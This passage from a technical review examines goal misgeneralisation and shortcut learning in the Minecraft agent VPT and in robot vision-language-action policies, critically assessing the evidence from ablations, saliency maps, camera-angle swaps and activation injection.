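The ablations noticeably changed the probability of attacking only on frames where VPT was already uncertain whether to attack. This may partly be an artefact of measuring probabilities. An ablation strong enough to raise a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99.99% only to 99.996%. Jucys and colleagues repeated the comparison with log probabilities and saw almost the same pattern, except that they found some effect at low probabilities. Log probabilities make small changes easier to see only at that end of the scale, and they too hardly change close to 100%. The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would have shown whether the ablations had any influence on the confident attacks.

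Removing one number out of 8,192 is also a weak intervention, since others may carry the same information. In *Mining the Diamond Miner* (2023), Joseph and colleagues had ablated whole heads. One head strongly affected VPT's preference for attacking, yet VPT completed its tasks just as well without it.

Steering had a more visible effect. Jucys and colleagues recorded activations from an early layer when VPT was in front of a tree and when it was in an empty field, then added three times the difference to its activations during play. This made VPT keep punching the air. When they subtracted the same amount instead, VPT didn't punch a tree right in front of it. Adding the activations also made VPT lose abilities, so this was a crude way of controlling it. Jucys and colleagues didn't report whether the villager produces the same activations as a tree.

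### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues looked for this behaviour because image networks often recognise objects by unreliable cues. They began with ordinary villages, where villagers sometimes stand under trees. VPT occasionally attacked one, but stopped when the villager ran away. So they fixed a villager in place with four invisible barrier blocks and put leaves and logs above him. Killing him took around 20 punches.

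Their explanation is that VPT mistakes a stationary villager in brown clothes under green leaves for a tree trunk. Some of the evidence comes from saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's output. When a tree was far away, the maps highlighted its foliage more than its trunk. A picture of one layer's activations showed no clear boundary between villager and tree, but it reduced many channels to three colours, which could have hidden the difference.

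Saliency maps are easy to over-interpret. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims about game-playing agents that were based on such maps, and found further experimental evidence for only three. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, one map highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlight did not move with the gap. They recommend changing the state of the game and checking whether the explanation still holds.

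Building the villager-tree was a change of that kind, and it shows that the arrangement as a whole can trigger an attack, but not which features matter. Jucys and colleagues report no test in which they changed the villager's clothes or removed the leaves. It's also unclear whether standing still matters, because a villager who runs off also leaves the tree's shade and gets out of reach. If anything, the saliency maps suggest that the leaves matter, and it's still reasonable to guess that the brown clothes do.

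Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated two features, colour and shape, in a simpler game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour counted for more than shape. The equivalent test for VPT would use a villager in white under leaves and a villager in brown under open sky.

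### Why a single run is weak evidence

VPT computes a probability for each action, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In front of a tree, the probability of attacking is often above 99.99%, so chance hardly matters. Between two villagers under leaves, the probabilities might be 40% for turning left, 40% for turning right and 20% for neither. In about 100 runs from this same start, VPT went to each villager roughly half the time. In several runs it passed both and headed for trees further away, and once it turned round and walked away.

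Jucys and colleagues also wondered what makes VPT start on a crafting table, which requires logs, so they gave it enough logs at the start of an episode. In the first attempt, which they hadn't recorded, VPT opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to find trees. It used the logs in most of the other episodes, and took more than 500 further episodes to repeat what it did in the first. The first episode alone could have suggested that VPT has to chop wood before it can craft.

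If VPT drops the logs once in 500 episodes, the chance of seeing it on the first try is 0.2%. Such a sighting is less remarkable than it seems, because researchers try many situations and remember the strange results. They can also miss a behaviour that is more common. One that occurs in 3% of episodes has a 5% chance of not appearing in 100 runs.

Comparisons take even more processor time. If a change of clothes lowered the killing rate from 30% to 20%, detecting this reliably would take about 300 runs with each villager, or 150 hours at 15 minutes of processor time per run. This is why Jucys and colleagues measured the effects of their ablations using the agent's action probabilities on recorded frames. This method removes the randomness, but it can't show where a different action would have led.

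### A wrong goal or a mistaken tree

Jucys and colleagues call the attack a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. The standard example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

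Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, chose their examples by three tests:

1. The agent behaves well in training and badly in the new situation.
2. It visibly keeps its abilities there.
3. There is some non-trivial task that it performs almost perfectly in the new situation, which can be called its goal.

VPT easily passes the second, since it walks up to the villager, aims and keeps punching. The third is harder, because "kill villagers" is a poor candidate: VPT stops attacking them when they run away. "Attack whatever looks like a tree" fits better, but that just restates that VPT mistook him for a tree.

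Langosco and colleagues' formal definition leads to the same difficulty. Besides a low reward, it requires that

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

on average over the agent's runs τ. The left side is the probability of the run if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is its probability under fixed rules with no goal, averaged in the same way. A rule like "punch brown things under leaves" already predicts much of what VPT did to the villager.

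VPT's next actions also suggest that it misperceived the villager. After punching him, it looked up to chop the logs above in one episode, and in another it checked its inventory, as it normally does after attacking a tree. The inventory was empty. But VPT doesn't treat the villager entirely like a tree. When both were present, the saliency maps put slightly more weight on the tree. In a preliminary experiment, Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack to which VPT gave a probability below 99%. VPT then left the villager alone and still chopped a tree, though it later got stuck trying to dig through grass.

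The distinction affects what a developer should do. Better image recognition should help if VPT mistook the villager for a tree trunk. It would not help if VPT recognised him and attacked anyway, which its reward did little to discourage, since killing a villager only wasted time. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more capable agent with the wrong goal may pursue that goal more effectively. On the present evidence, it is more likely that VPT mistook the villager for a tree. Shah and colleagues' definition can still cover this mistake, because it concerns behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

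### Imitation or reinforcement learning

VPT almost certainly learned to recognise trees by imitation. Gathering a log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, which an untrained policy will practically never produce by chance. When Baker and colleagues trained an agent from scratch with reinforcement learning, it never learned to collect logs reliably. The model trained only by imitation did, and it also hunted animals and killed zombies, so it had also copied attacking living things. During later reinforcement learning, a penalty for departing from the earlier policy helped preserve these habits.

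Reinforcement learning could still have made the mistake worse. It rewarded VPT for getting logs within a ten-minute episode, which favours attacking anything trunk-like without looking more closely.

Showing the model the same villager before and after reinforcement learning would test whether that training is responsible for the attack. Such versions of the model exist, and *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) used several of them as starting points for a Minecraft agent that follows instructions. If the imitation-only version attacks as readily once it has reached the villager, reinforcement learning isn't needed to explain the attack. Counting attacks per episode would be misleading, because that version is worse at finding trees. The comparison should also include several training runs with different random starting values, because Jucys and colleagues studied a single trained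 model and warn that retraining might produce one that treats the villager differently.

STEVE-1 makes similar mistakes, but they can't settle the question because it is built on VPT. When Jucys and colleagues told it to chop trees in a village, it spent several minutes destroying a house. When Lifshitz and colleagues showed it a video of someone punching a cow, it sometimes punched whichever animal was nearest. They noticed fewer such errors with more training data, though they didn't measure this closely.

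### Later game-playing agents

Developers have since extended the approach beyond Minecraft. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, again with automatically extracted actions. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether scale makes a policy rely on the right information, using models of up to 1.2 billion parameters trained on over 8,300 hours of recorded play.

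The researchers replaced some of the frames in a recording with frames from another scene of the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. Larger models and larger datasets generally gave larger shifts, except with very little data. This suggests that scaling up makes a policy rely more on the image and less on copying its last action. The result is less informative about the attack on the villager, because a policy that attacks anything brown under leaves is also relying on the image.

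Reporting an agent's best run can also hide its occasional mistakes. For their human evaluation, Yue and colleagues ran each model three times from each starting point and used the best run. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports the best of at least five runs on web games. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three runs and an 83% chance in five. Best-run results show what an agent can do at its best, so they are of little use for explaining what it usually does.

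*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines why a wrong goal can survive reinforcement learning. Training usually maximises average reward, which a mistake in a very rare situation barely lowers. The paper instead considers minimising regret, the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward, in the situation where that gap is largest. It proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training maximises average reward but not when it minimises this worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. For VPT, minimising regret would work only if the training worlds included villagers under leaves and the reward penalised their deaths.

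Research on how game-playing networks work internally has also become more ambitious. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains how a network plans its moves in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and criticizes much earlier work on games for finding concepts in a network without explaining the algorithm that uses them. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for readable features in an agent that must discover a hidden sorting rule. Both games are far simpler to observe than Minecraft, where a researcher must first work out which of the thousands of pixels belong to the villager.

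## Robot arms that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

Open X-Embodiment (OXE) is a public collection of more than a million recordings of robots at work, and many robot policies have been trained on it. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three of these policies in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel", a task from Bridge, one of the datasets in the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in another dataset, RT-1.

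The two datasets differ in their robots, their backgrounds and much else, so this test doesn't show which difference misled the policies. Xing and colleagues also set up a simpler case with a real robot arm, two cameras and π0, an earlier vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence. They made 20 recordings of the arm putting a bag of tissues on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of the arm putting a bag of snacks there, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings, then asked for one bag while giving the model images from the camera that had filmed only the other task. The arm went for the other bag, which the recordings had paired with that camera.

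All 40 recordings fit both the rule "do what the sentence asks" and the rule "fetch the bag paired with the camera angle". As with the fridge and the microwave, training on these recordings can't distinguish between the two rules. The misleading cue here comes from how people organised the recording sessions, whereas in the driving policies' causal confusion it was a trace of the driver's own actions.

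### A collection in separate pieces

Xing and colleagues treat each observation as the result of many factors. The relevant factors, u, influence the expert's action. In the example, these are the instruction and the position of the object it names. The irrelevant factors, v, such as the camera angle and the background, do not influence the action. A policy relies on a shortcut if its action changes with v while u stays the same. A policy can learn a shortcut when u and v are not independent in the training data, so that one predicts the other.

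Large robot collections create such links because each laboratory's contribution, or sub-dataset, varies little within itself and has almost nothing in common with the others. Xing and colleagues call this lack of overlap fragmentation. To measure variety, they took 27 sub-datasets of OXE and used pretrained image networks to turn the first frame of each recording into a vector of length 1. The score for a sub-dataset is

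diversity = 1 / average of exp(−t‖a − b‖²)

over pairs of frames a and b, with t = 20. An identical pair adds 1 to the average, and a pair at right angles adds practically nothing. If one random pair in 100 is identical and the rest are very different, the score is about 100. Ordinary image collections scored far higher than the robot sub-datasets. Even DROID, a recent dataset that aims for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude.

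The tasks hardly overlap either. Of the 182,158 tasks in OXE, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten. Ji, Polavaram and colleagues (2025) report in *OXE-AugE* that four types of robot account for over 85% of the real recordings, and that most of the datasets show one robot in one fixed setting. The background can therefore reveal a good deal about which task comes next.

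### Two datasets with nothing in common

Suppose a collection consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints. Within each one, task and viewpoint are independent. The entropy H measures uncertainty in bits, so it is 0 if there is only one possibility and 2 if there are four equally likely ones. The mutual information I(u,v) is the number of bits by which knowing the viewpoint reduces uncertainty about the task.

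Identifying a task in the whole collection takes one bit to say which sub-dataset it belongs to, plus the average uncertainty within the sub-datasets:

H(u) = 1 + (H(u₁) + H(u₂)) / 2

The same holds for the viewpoint v. Seeing the viewpoint reveals the sub-dataset and nothing more, so I(u,v) = 1. Xing and colleagues divide this by the average of H(u) and H(v) to get the normalised mutual information:

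2I(u,v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 2 / (2 + C/2) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂) is the total variety within the sub-datasets. With one viewpoint and one task in each, as in the experiment with the two bags, C = 0 and the value is 1. With four equally likely viewpoints and four equally likely bowl positions in each, every entropy is 2 bits, C = 8 and the value is 1/3.

The viewpoint provides exactly one bit of information about the task in both cases, and only that bit's share of the total uncertainty has fallen. This share can be misleading because it can fall even when the viewpoint fully determines the task. For example, this happens with four viewpoints but only one task in each sub-dataset, where C = 4 and the value is 1/2.

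A more direct measure is how much a policy loses by ignoring the instruction. *APT* (2026) proves that this loss is at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. With one task per viewpoint the loss is zero, so training doesn't push the policy to use the instruction. With four tasks per viewpoint it can be as much as 2 bits, if nothing else in the image reveals the task. By this measure, it helps to add tasks at each viewpoint but not to add viewpoints, although extra viewpoints may still make the shortcut harder for a network to learn.

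Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound for sub-datasets that do overlap:

1 − C / (C + 4 − S)

Here S is the sum, over both sub-datasets, of the share of recordings whose task also occurs in the other sub-dataset and the share whose viewpoint does. With complete overlap, S = 4 and the bound is 0. But the proof works only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both. Suppose two laboratories both use a left and a right camera and both record tasks A and B. One uses the left camera 99% of the time and records task A 99% of the time, while the other does the same with the right camera and task B. The formula gives 0, but the true value is 0.86. Having a few recordings in common would therefore do little to weaken the link between viewpoint and task.

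### Swapping the camera angles in simulation

To test their account under controlled conditions, Xing and colleagues used ten simulated tasks from Libero. Every task is to put a bowl on a red plate, but the bowl starts in a different place each time. They divided the tasks between two sub-datasets, filmed each from its own range of camera angles, trained a policy on both, and then tested it with the angles swapped. A policy that relies on the angle will reach for where the bowl stood in the recordings from that angle, even though the bowl is now somewhere else.

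The study tested three kinds of model. Diffusion Policy sees images but receives no instruction. MiniVLA is a vision-language-action model with under a billion parameters, trained from scratch on robot data. π0 had already been trained on large robot datasets. People watched videos of the runs and gave each run a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly did the task that went with the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous and 0 if it tried to do the right task. The paper doesn't state how many people scored each run or whether they knew which model they were watching.

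Widening each range of camera angles, moving the two ranges closer together and adding bowl positions all made the policies rely less on the shortcut, except that extra bowl positions did not help Diffusion Policy. Xing and colleagues suspect that, without an instruction, it has trouble picking out the parts of the image that matter. Shortcut scores fell before the policies had any successes, so a policy can stop following the camera before it can do the task.

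The test with wider ranges doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because widening the ranges around fixed centres also brought their edges closer together. Xing and colleagues also chose each model's angles to capture the point where its behaviour changed, so their curves show the direction of each effect but can't be used to compare models.

In one experiment, MiniVLA did worse when trained on more viewpoints. Its success rate on swapped angles dropped to zero when the training recordings had ten viewpoints, one for each task, instead of two. The calculation above explains why. If five tasks share each of two viewpoints, C is 4.64 bits and the normalised mutual information is 0.46. With a separate viewpoint for each task, the normalised mutual information is 1, because each determines the other.

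Xing and colleagues found the same flaw inside some of the real sub-datasets. In one from Berkeley, people's activity in the room changed the background at about the same time as the task changed. The lighting in another sub-dataset, Language Table, changed occasionally, but this was harmless because the changes were independent of the task.

### A third object for both cameras

If the missing overlap causes the fault, adding a task filmed by both cameras should help. To test this on the real arm, Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both viewpoints, with the instruction to place paper in a basket. As an alternative, they used an image model called ZeroNVS to redraw every original frame as it might look from the other camera. They then retested π0 on the swapped pairings.

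| Training data for π0 | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the paper as a third object removed the shortcut, even though the new recordings didn't show either of the original objects from the other camera. The camera still predicted which of those two objects to fetch, but no longer whether to fetch one of them or the paper, so training presumably favoured using the instruction. If the paper appears in half the recordings from each camera, the normalised mutual information falls from 1 to 0.4.

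Xing and colleagues describe only ten trials per condition, which would make 20 for the two swapped pairings. If so, a rise from 4 successes to 15 is very unlikely to be luck, but the difference between 15 and 11 could easily be. They report no control with an equal number of extra recordings of the old kind, so some of the gain in success may come from having more data. Extra recordings of the old kind would probably not have removed the shortcut, though, because they keep the misleading cues predictive, as *PerturBot* (2026) points out.

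Editing the objects in the images also reduced reliance on the shortcut. Xing and colleagues recorded a banana only from the left, with a yellow tablecloth, and a watermelon only from the right, without one. Pasting each fruit into the other's scenes lowered the shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25. They did not try this on the whole of OXE. Ji and colleagues have since edited 16 of its datasets to produce over 4.4 million recordings, but they replaced only the robot and left the scene and camera unchanged. That can weaken the correlation between robot and task, but not between camera and task. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) uses another remedy, in which teachers mark the relevant objects while they demonstrate.

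### The same recordings, different models

Work from 2026 supports the idea that familiar scenes make the instruction almost unnecessary. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from Libero tasks and tested three models that succeed on at least 94% of runs with it. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 69.1% of runs, π0.5 on 51.7% and π0 on 18.5%. In the part of Libero where all tasks share one scene and differ only in the instruction, no model succeeded on more than 10.2%. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of runs across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that had them.

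Fang and colleagues also gave the models new instructions in the old scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 0.4% of the time and the old one 78.6%. Much like Xing and colleagues, they blame this on recording only a few tasks in each scene.

But the data can't be the whole explanation, because models that learn from the same recordings behave differently. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated the Libero camera test with several models. They replaced the human scorers with a rule that counts a run as a shortcut if the gripper first closes nearer to the wrong location than to the right one. With the largest difference in camera angle, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of runs and SmolVLA, a much smaller model, in none. When they gave SmolVLA an older image-and-text backbone, the rate rose to 45%, with large differences between training runs.

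SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% of those runs, so it mostly failed in some other way. But it did take the shortcut in 27.5% of trials on a real robot, after training in which cup colour and background were both tied to the task.

π0.5 took the shortcut every time in the Libero test. Xing and colleagues had cited the carefully controlled data behind π0.5 as support for their account, since its developers largely avoided OXE. Good pretraining data evidently didn't protect it once Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings with a misleading cue.

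Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They pretrained two policies of the same design on recordings with artificially varied viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting, then trained both on Libero tasks with the camera angle tied to the task. One policy also learned to predict ordinary features of upcoming video frames. It had a shortcut score of 0.65 and never succeeded when the angles were swapped. The other learned to predict features that stay the same when the viewpoint or lighting changes. It had a shortcut score of 0.06 and succeeded 44% of the time with the angles swapped. The choice of features to predict mattered more here than the variety of the recordings.

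Gerigk and colleagues found a fix that doesn't change the recordings. During training, a second network learns to identify the task from the policy's visual features, while the visual part of the policy is trained to make this harder. Wen and colleagues used a similar method against copying. For π0, the shortcut rate fell from 99% to zero, and success with swapped camera angles rose from zero to 48%. Linear probes could still decode the task from the visual features afterwards, so the information was still there, but the policy no longer relied on it. The fix was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. All these tests involved only two tasks at a time.

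### Finding the particular cue

A dataset-level explanation helps someone decide what to record next. It correctly predicted that a shared third object would help and that a separate viewpoint for each task would do harm. But it can't show why the three policies reached for the coke can. Xing and colleagues say they have not identified which cues policies learn from collections as large as OXE, or which cues dominate when several are present.

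Changing the robot, the camera and the background in the spoon scene one at a time would help narrow down the cause. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) makes similar comparisons. It tests factors in pairs, ranks them by which dominates, and uses the ranking to choose new data. Another approach starts from individual demonstrations. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that rebalancing the data this way raised success from 44% to 84% on a task where the background colour had misled the robot.

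The cue can also be in the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models for a different object in a familiar scene. Three still did the scene's usual task. The other three, π0 and two related models, responded to the new instruction but usually reached for where the named object had been during training.

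## Robot arms that move to where an object used to be

Developers of robot policies usually report success rates on Libero, whose test runs repeat the training tasks with tiny changes to where the objects start. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects to other parts of the scene and tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeed in more than 90% of standard runs. On the Goal suite, ten tasks set in one scene, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded after the move, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs. Its results varied widely between tasks, with success in 88% to 98% of runs on three of them and in none on at least five others.

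Changing an object's colour or size, or rewording the instruction, barely lowered most scores. Zhou and colleagues doubt that these scores reflect understanding, because the arm made nearly the same movement even when they removed the target object or replaced the instruction with nonsense.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, mostly milder ones. Altering the layout lowered π0's success rate from 94.2% to 70.4% and OpenVLA-OFT's from 97.1% to 77.1%. These figures average the effects of adding distracting objects, which made little difference to several models, and moving the target, which made a large difference. Starting the arm in a different pose lowered success rates even more, to 6.6% for π0. A policy that had memorised a sequence of small steps would fail in the same way, because those steps lead somewhere else from a different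 starting point.

Newer models do better on altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all seven kinds of change for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5, though its method alone doesn't solve large rearrangements of the objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a model that falls from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% on the altered ones without extra training.

In Libero's Object suite, the robot has to pick up a named item and drop it in a basket. The item stands in the centre of the scene in five of the ten tasks and in the top-right corner in the other five. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (Li, 2025) moved the item somewhere else, and four policies failed in every run. The arm still went to the item's old position, picked up whatever stood there and dropped it in the basket, behaviour that a success rate doesn't show.

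Li then left the items in their usual places but used only two instructions, "pick up the cream cheese" for every item in the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every item in the corner. The policies still picked up the item in that position in 86% to 99% of runs, although the cream cheese and the soup were elsewhere in the scene. They seem to have learned to respond to "cream cheese" by picking up whatever is in the centre. Li calls this spatial overfitting.

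### Replaying one run's activations in another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used activation injection to find out where in the network such movements come from. They first record a source run, for example one in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. They then start a destination run with a different task and overwrite some of the network's activations at every step t:

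h_destination(ℓ, t) ← h_source(ℓ, t),  for ℓ = 16 and 17

Here h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations of layer ℓ in the action expert. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers, numbered from 0, so layers 16 and 17 are the last two. The camera images still show the destination task.

The robot then almost always fails the destination task. To see whether it does the source task instead, Grant and colleagues compare the direction of its actions with those in the two original runs:

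Δ = cos(injected, source) − cos(injected, destination)

The cosine is 1 for two actions in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The override rate is the share of cases in which Δ is positive. The main figures leave out near-ties, where Δ lies between −0.05 and 0.05. An appendix counts them, and for two of the models it uses the gripper's motion instead of the actions.

| Model | Success on destination task | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties included | Override rate by gripper motion, ties included |
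|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% | – |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% | – |

Only π0.5 gives a clear result whether or not ties are counted. X-VLA's rate falls from 99.8% to 39.5% when they are, because most of its cases were too close to call.

Ties can't explain the low figure for GR00T, since they made up only 5.6% of its cases. Its actions resembled the source task slightly more often than not, but its gripper nearly always moved more like it had in the destination run. So the injection seems to have disrupted the destination task without making the arm do the source task. The result also depended on the tasks. Measured by actions, the override rate was 85.6% on the Goal suite and 33.3% on long tasks.

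SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two interventions. Injecting foreign activations into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting them into its backbone gave 25.6%. After backbone injections, the arm tended to stall instead of reaching for the wrong place.

### Ruling out a mere disturbance

Injection puts the network in an unusual state, and that alone might make the arm fall back on some familiar movement. For π0.5, only 0.4% of the injected activations at layer 16 fell within the range that covers 95% of natural ones. To test this, Grant and colleagues injected random activations of the same size into the same layers. Over 200 runs the override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected if the movement were unrelated to either task. The random activations were at least as unusual as the real ones, so the content of the injection matters.

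They also fine-tuned π0.5 on different amounts of data. Injection redirected all 54 runs whether the model had learned from 168 demonstrations or 1,693. Without injection, one run in 54 counted as redirected.

Grant and colleagues describe the injected content as a motor program. A program has an order, so they shuffled the steps of the source run before injecting them. The override rate fell from 100% to 87.0% in one version of π0.5 and to between 70% and 83% in three others. Most of the effect remains without the original order, so a high override rate shows only that the arm's behaviour is biased towards the source task.

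Comparing whole paths gives better evidence that the arm carries out the source movement. This method aligns two paths that may run at different speeds, then measures the distance between them. On the Goal suite, the gripper's path was closer to the source run in 90.7% of 270 runs. On long tasks, it was closer in 45.8% of 24 runs, a result Grant and colleagues attribute to runs that ended early.

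### A real arm closes on empty air

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, including putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. The trained model succeeded in 76.2% of runs on these tasks.

When the arm was told to put the toy in the bowl but activations from a stacking run were injected, it stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When it was told to stack the blocks and the activations came from a toy run, it put the toy in the bowl in 18 of 26. In the other 8, it first reached for the toy and went wrong only after failing to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the task it hadn't been told to do in 49 runs, and with random activations it did so once in 48.

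They then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 injected runs, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong colour order.

### What overwriting the last layers can show

The 50 returns to an empty spot look like proof that π0.5 remembers places instead of finding objects. But the method practically guarantees them. The last layer of the action expert determines the correction that each refining pass adds to the initial random numbers ε. If every pass uses the source run's last layer, the corrections add up to a_source − ε_source. The final action is then

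a = a_source + (ε − ε_source)

whatever the camera shows. On the real arm, Grant and colleagues reused the source run's random numbers as well, so ε = ε_source and the arm received the recorded actions. They checked in simulation that the match is exact. An arm that replays recorded actions will go to the recorded place even if the policy originally found that place by looking.

Without injected activations, the same policy reached for the moved object when Grant and colleagues gave it the instruction for the source task. They accept that the fixed position therefore comes from the injected activations. The experiment establishes that the last layers hold a finished movement that no longer depends on where the object is. It does not show how earlier layers computed that movement, or whether they used the image or memory.

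The simulated runs used fresh random numbers each time. In two trials, this changed the action by 2.18 and 3.73, while the action had a length of 1.03. Because the noise differs between actions, it presumably averages out over a run and leaves the general direction. This would also explain why the average cosine with the source run was only 0.55 in a later test, even though all 35 runs counted as redirected.

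That test also tried weaker injections, which mixed the source activations with the live ones:

h = (1 − α) h_live + α h_source

With α at 0.25, 4 of 35 runs followed the source task, and at 0.5, 34 did. At these settings the camera could still influence the movement, but the mixing happens in two layers, one after the other, so at α = 0.5 only about a quarter of what layer 16 computed from the live images remains. A simple weighted average of two movements would switch to the source task at about the same point.

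Even the word "coordinates" is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Grant and colleagues concede that the positions could be relative to the scene instead of the workspace. Moving the whole simulated scene as one block would distinguish these possibilities, but they didn't try it. The Libero results may also have a simpler explanation. π0.5's actions there are small changes in the gripper's position, so repeating them from the same starting pose leads to the same place even if no layer contains its coordinates.

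The failures that Li and Zhou and colleagues found are better evidence that some policies recall positions, because nobody had altered the network. It's unclear why the policy on the real arm did better. Its demonstrations may have varied the positions of objects more than Libero's do.

### When the instruction matters

A linear probe on the late layers of each of the five models can identify the kind of prompt the model received, such as a correct, empty or negated one, with over 99% accuracy. In an early version of the study with three models, Grant and colleagues concluded that "vision completely dominates language", because π0.5 seemed to succeed as often with an empty prompt as with the correct one. In the larger tests reported in the latest version, π0.5 no longer succeeds as often with an empty prompt.

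| Model | Object suite, correct prompt | Object suite, empty prompt | Goal suite, correct prompt | Goal suite, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 100.0% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0.0% | – | – |

All tasks in the Goal suite share a scene, and every model tested on it does badly without an instruction, as in the tests by Fang and colleagues. But differences between scenes don't explain the range from 0% to 96% within the Object suite, where all five models could in principle identify the task from the same images.

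Failure with an empty prompt doesn't prove that a model understands the correct one, because the empty prompt may be too unfamiliar for the model to act on. SmolVLA failed all 12 runs with an empty, one-word or irrelevant prompt and succeeded in 11 of 12 with the real instruction. But another version of SmolVLA, trained on the benchmark MetaWorld, did almost as well on easy tasks with an empty prompt (82%) as with the correct one (85%). When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 runs, compared with 86.7% for the ordinary instruction. It presumably ignored the "not" because no demonstration had paired "do not" with an arm that stays still.

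Steering gives better evidence that the instruction has a role. When Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words, π0.5 did the intended task on the Goal suite in 12 of 150 runs. They then computed a single direction from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler, and added it to the activations at the instruction's positions in layer 2 of the backbone. Success rose to 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 for the real instruction, 6 for a random direction and 2 for a direction from another task.

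Similar edits worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T but not on OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images, instruction and actions in one network. In this experiment the images stayed live and the edit came early, so the action expert still had to produce the movement. This supports the view that the backbone selects the task, but the objects were in their usual places and there was no competing instruction.

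According to Grant and colleagues, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw a fine-tuned π0.5 fail on a real robot when objects moved, and blamed changes in the part of the network that processes images. Grant and colleagues disagree. Their probes identify the prompt with over 99% accuracy, so they conclude that the fault must lie later, in the part that produces actions. But identifying the prompt doesn't test whether the network has registered an object's new position.

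### Which words change the movement

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (October 2026) examined how individual words influence π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a later version of GR00T. They sampled 10,000 moments from demonstrations of Libero's long tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming an object that isn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

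Their method, activation patching, is a form of activation injection. They run the model on the changed instruction, restore the activations of one layer in the action expert to what they were under the original, and measure

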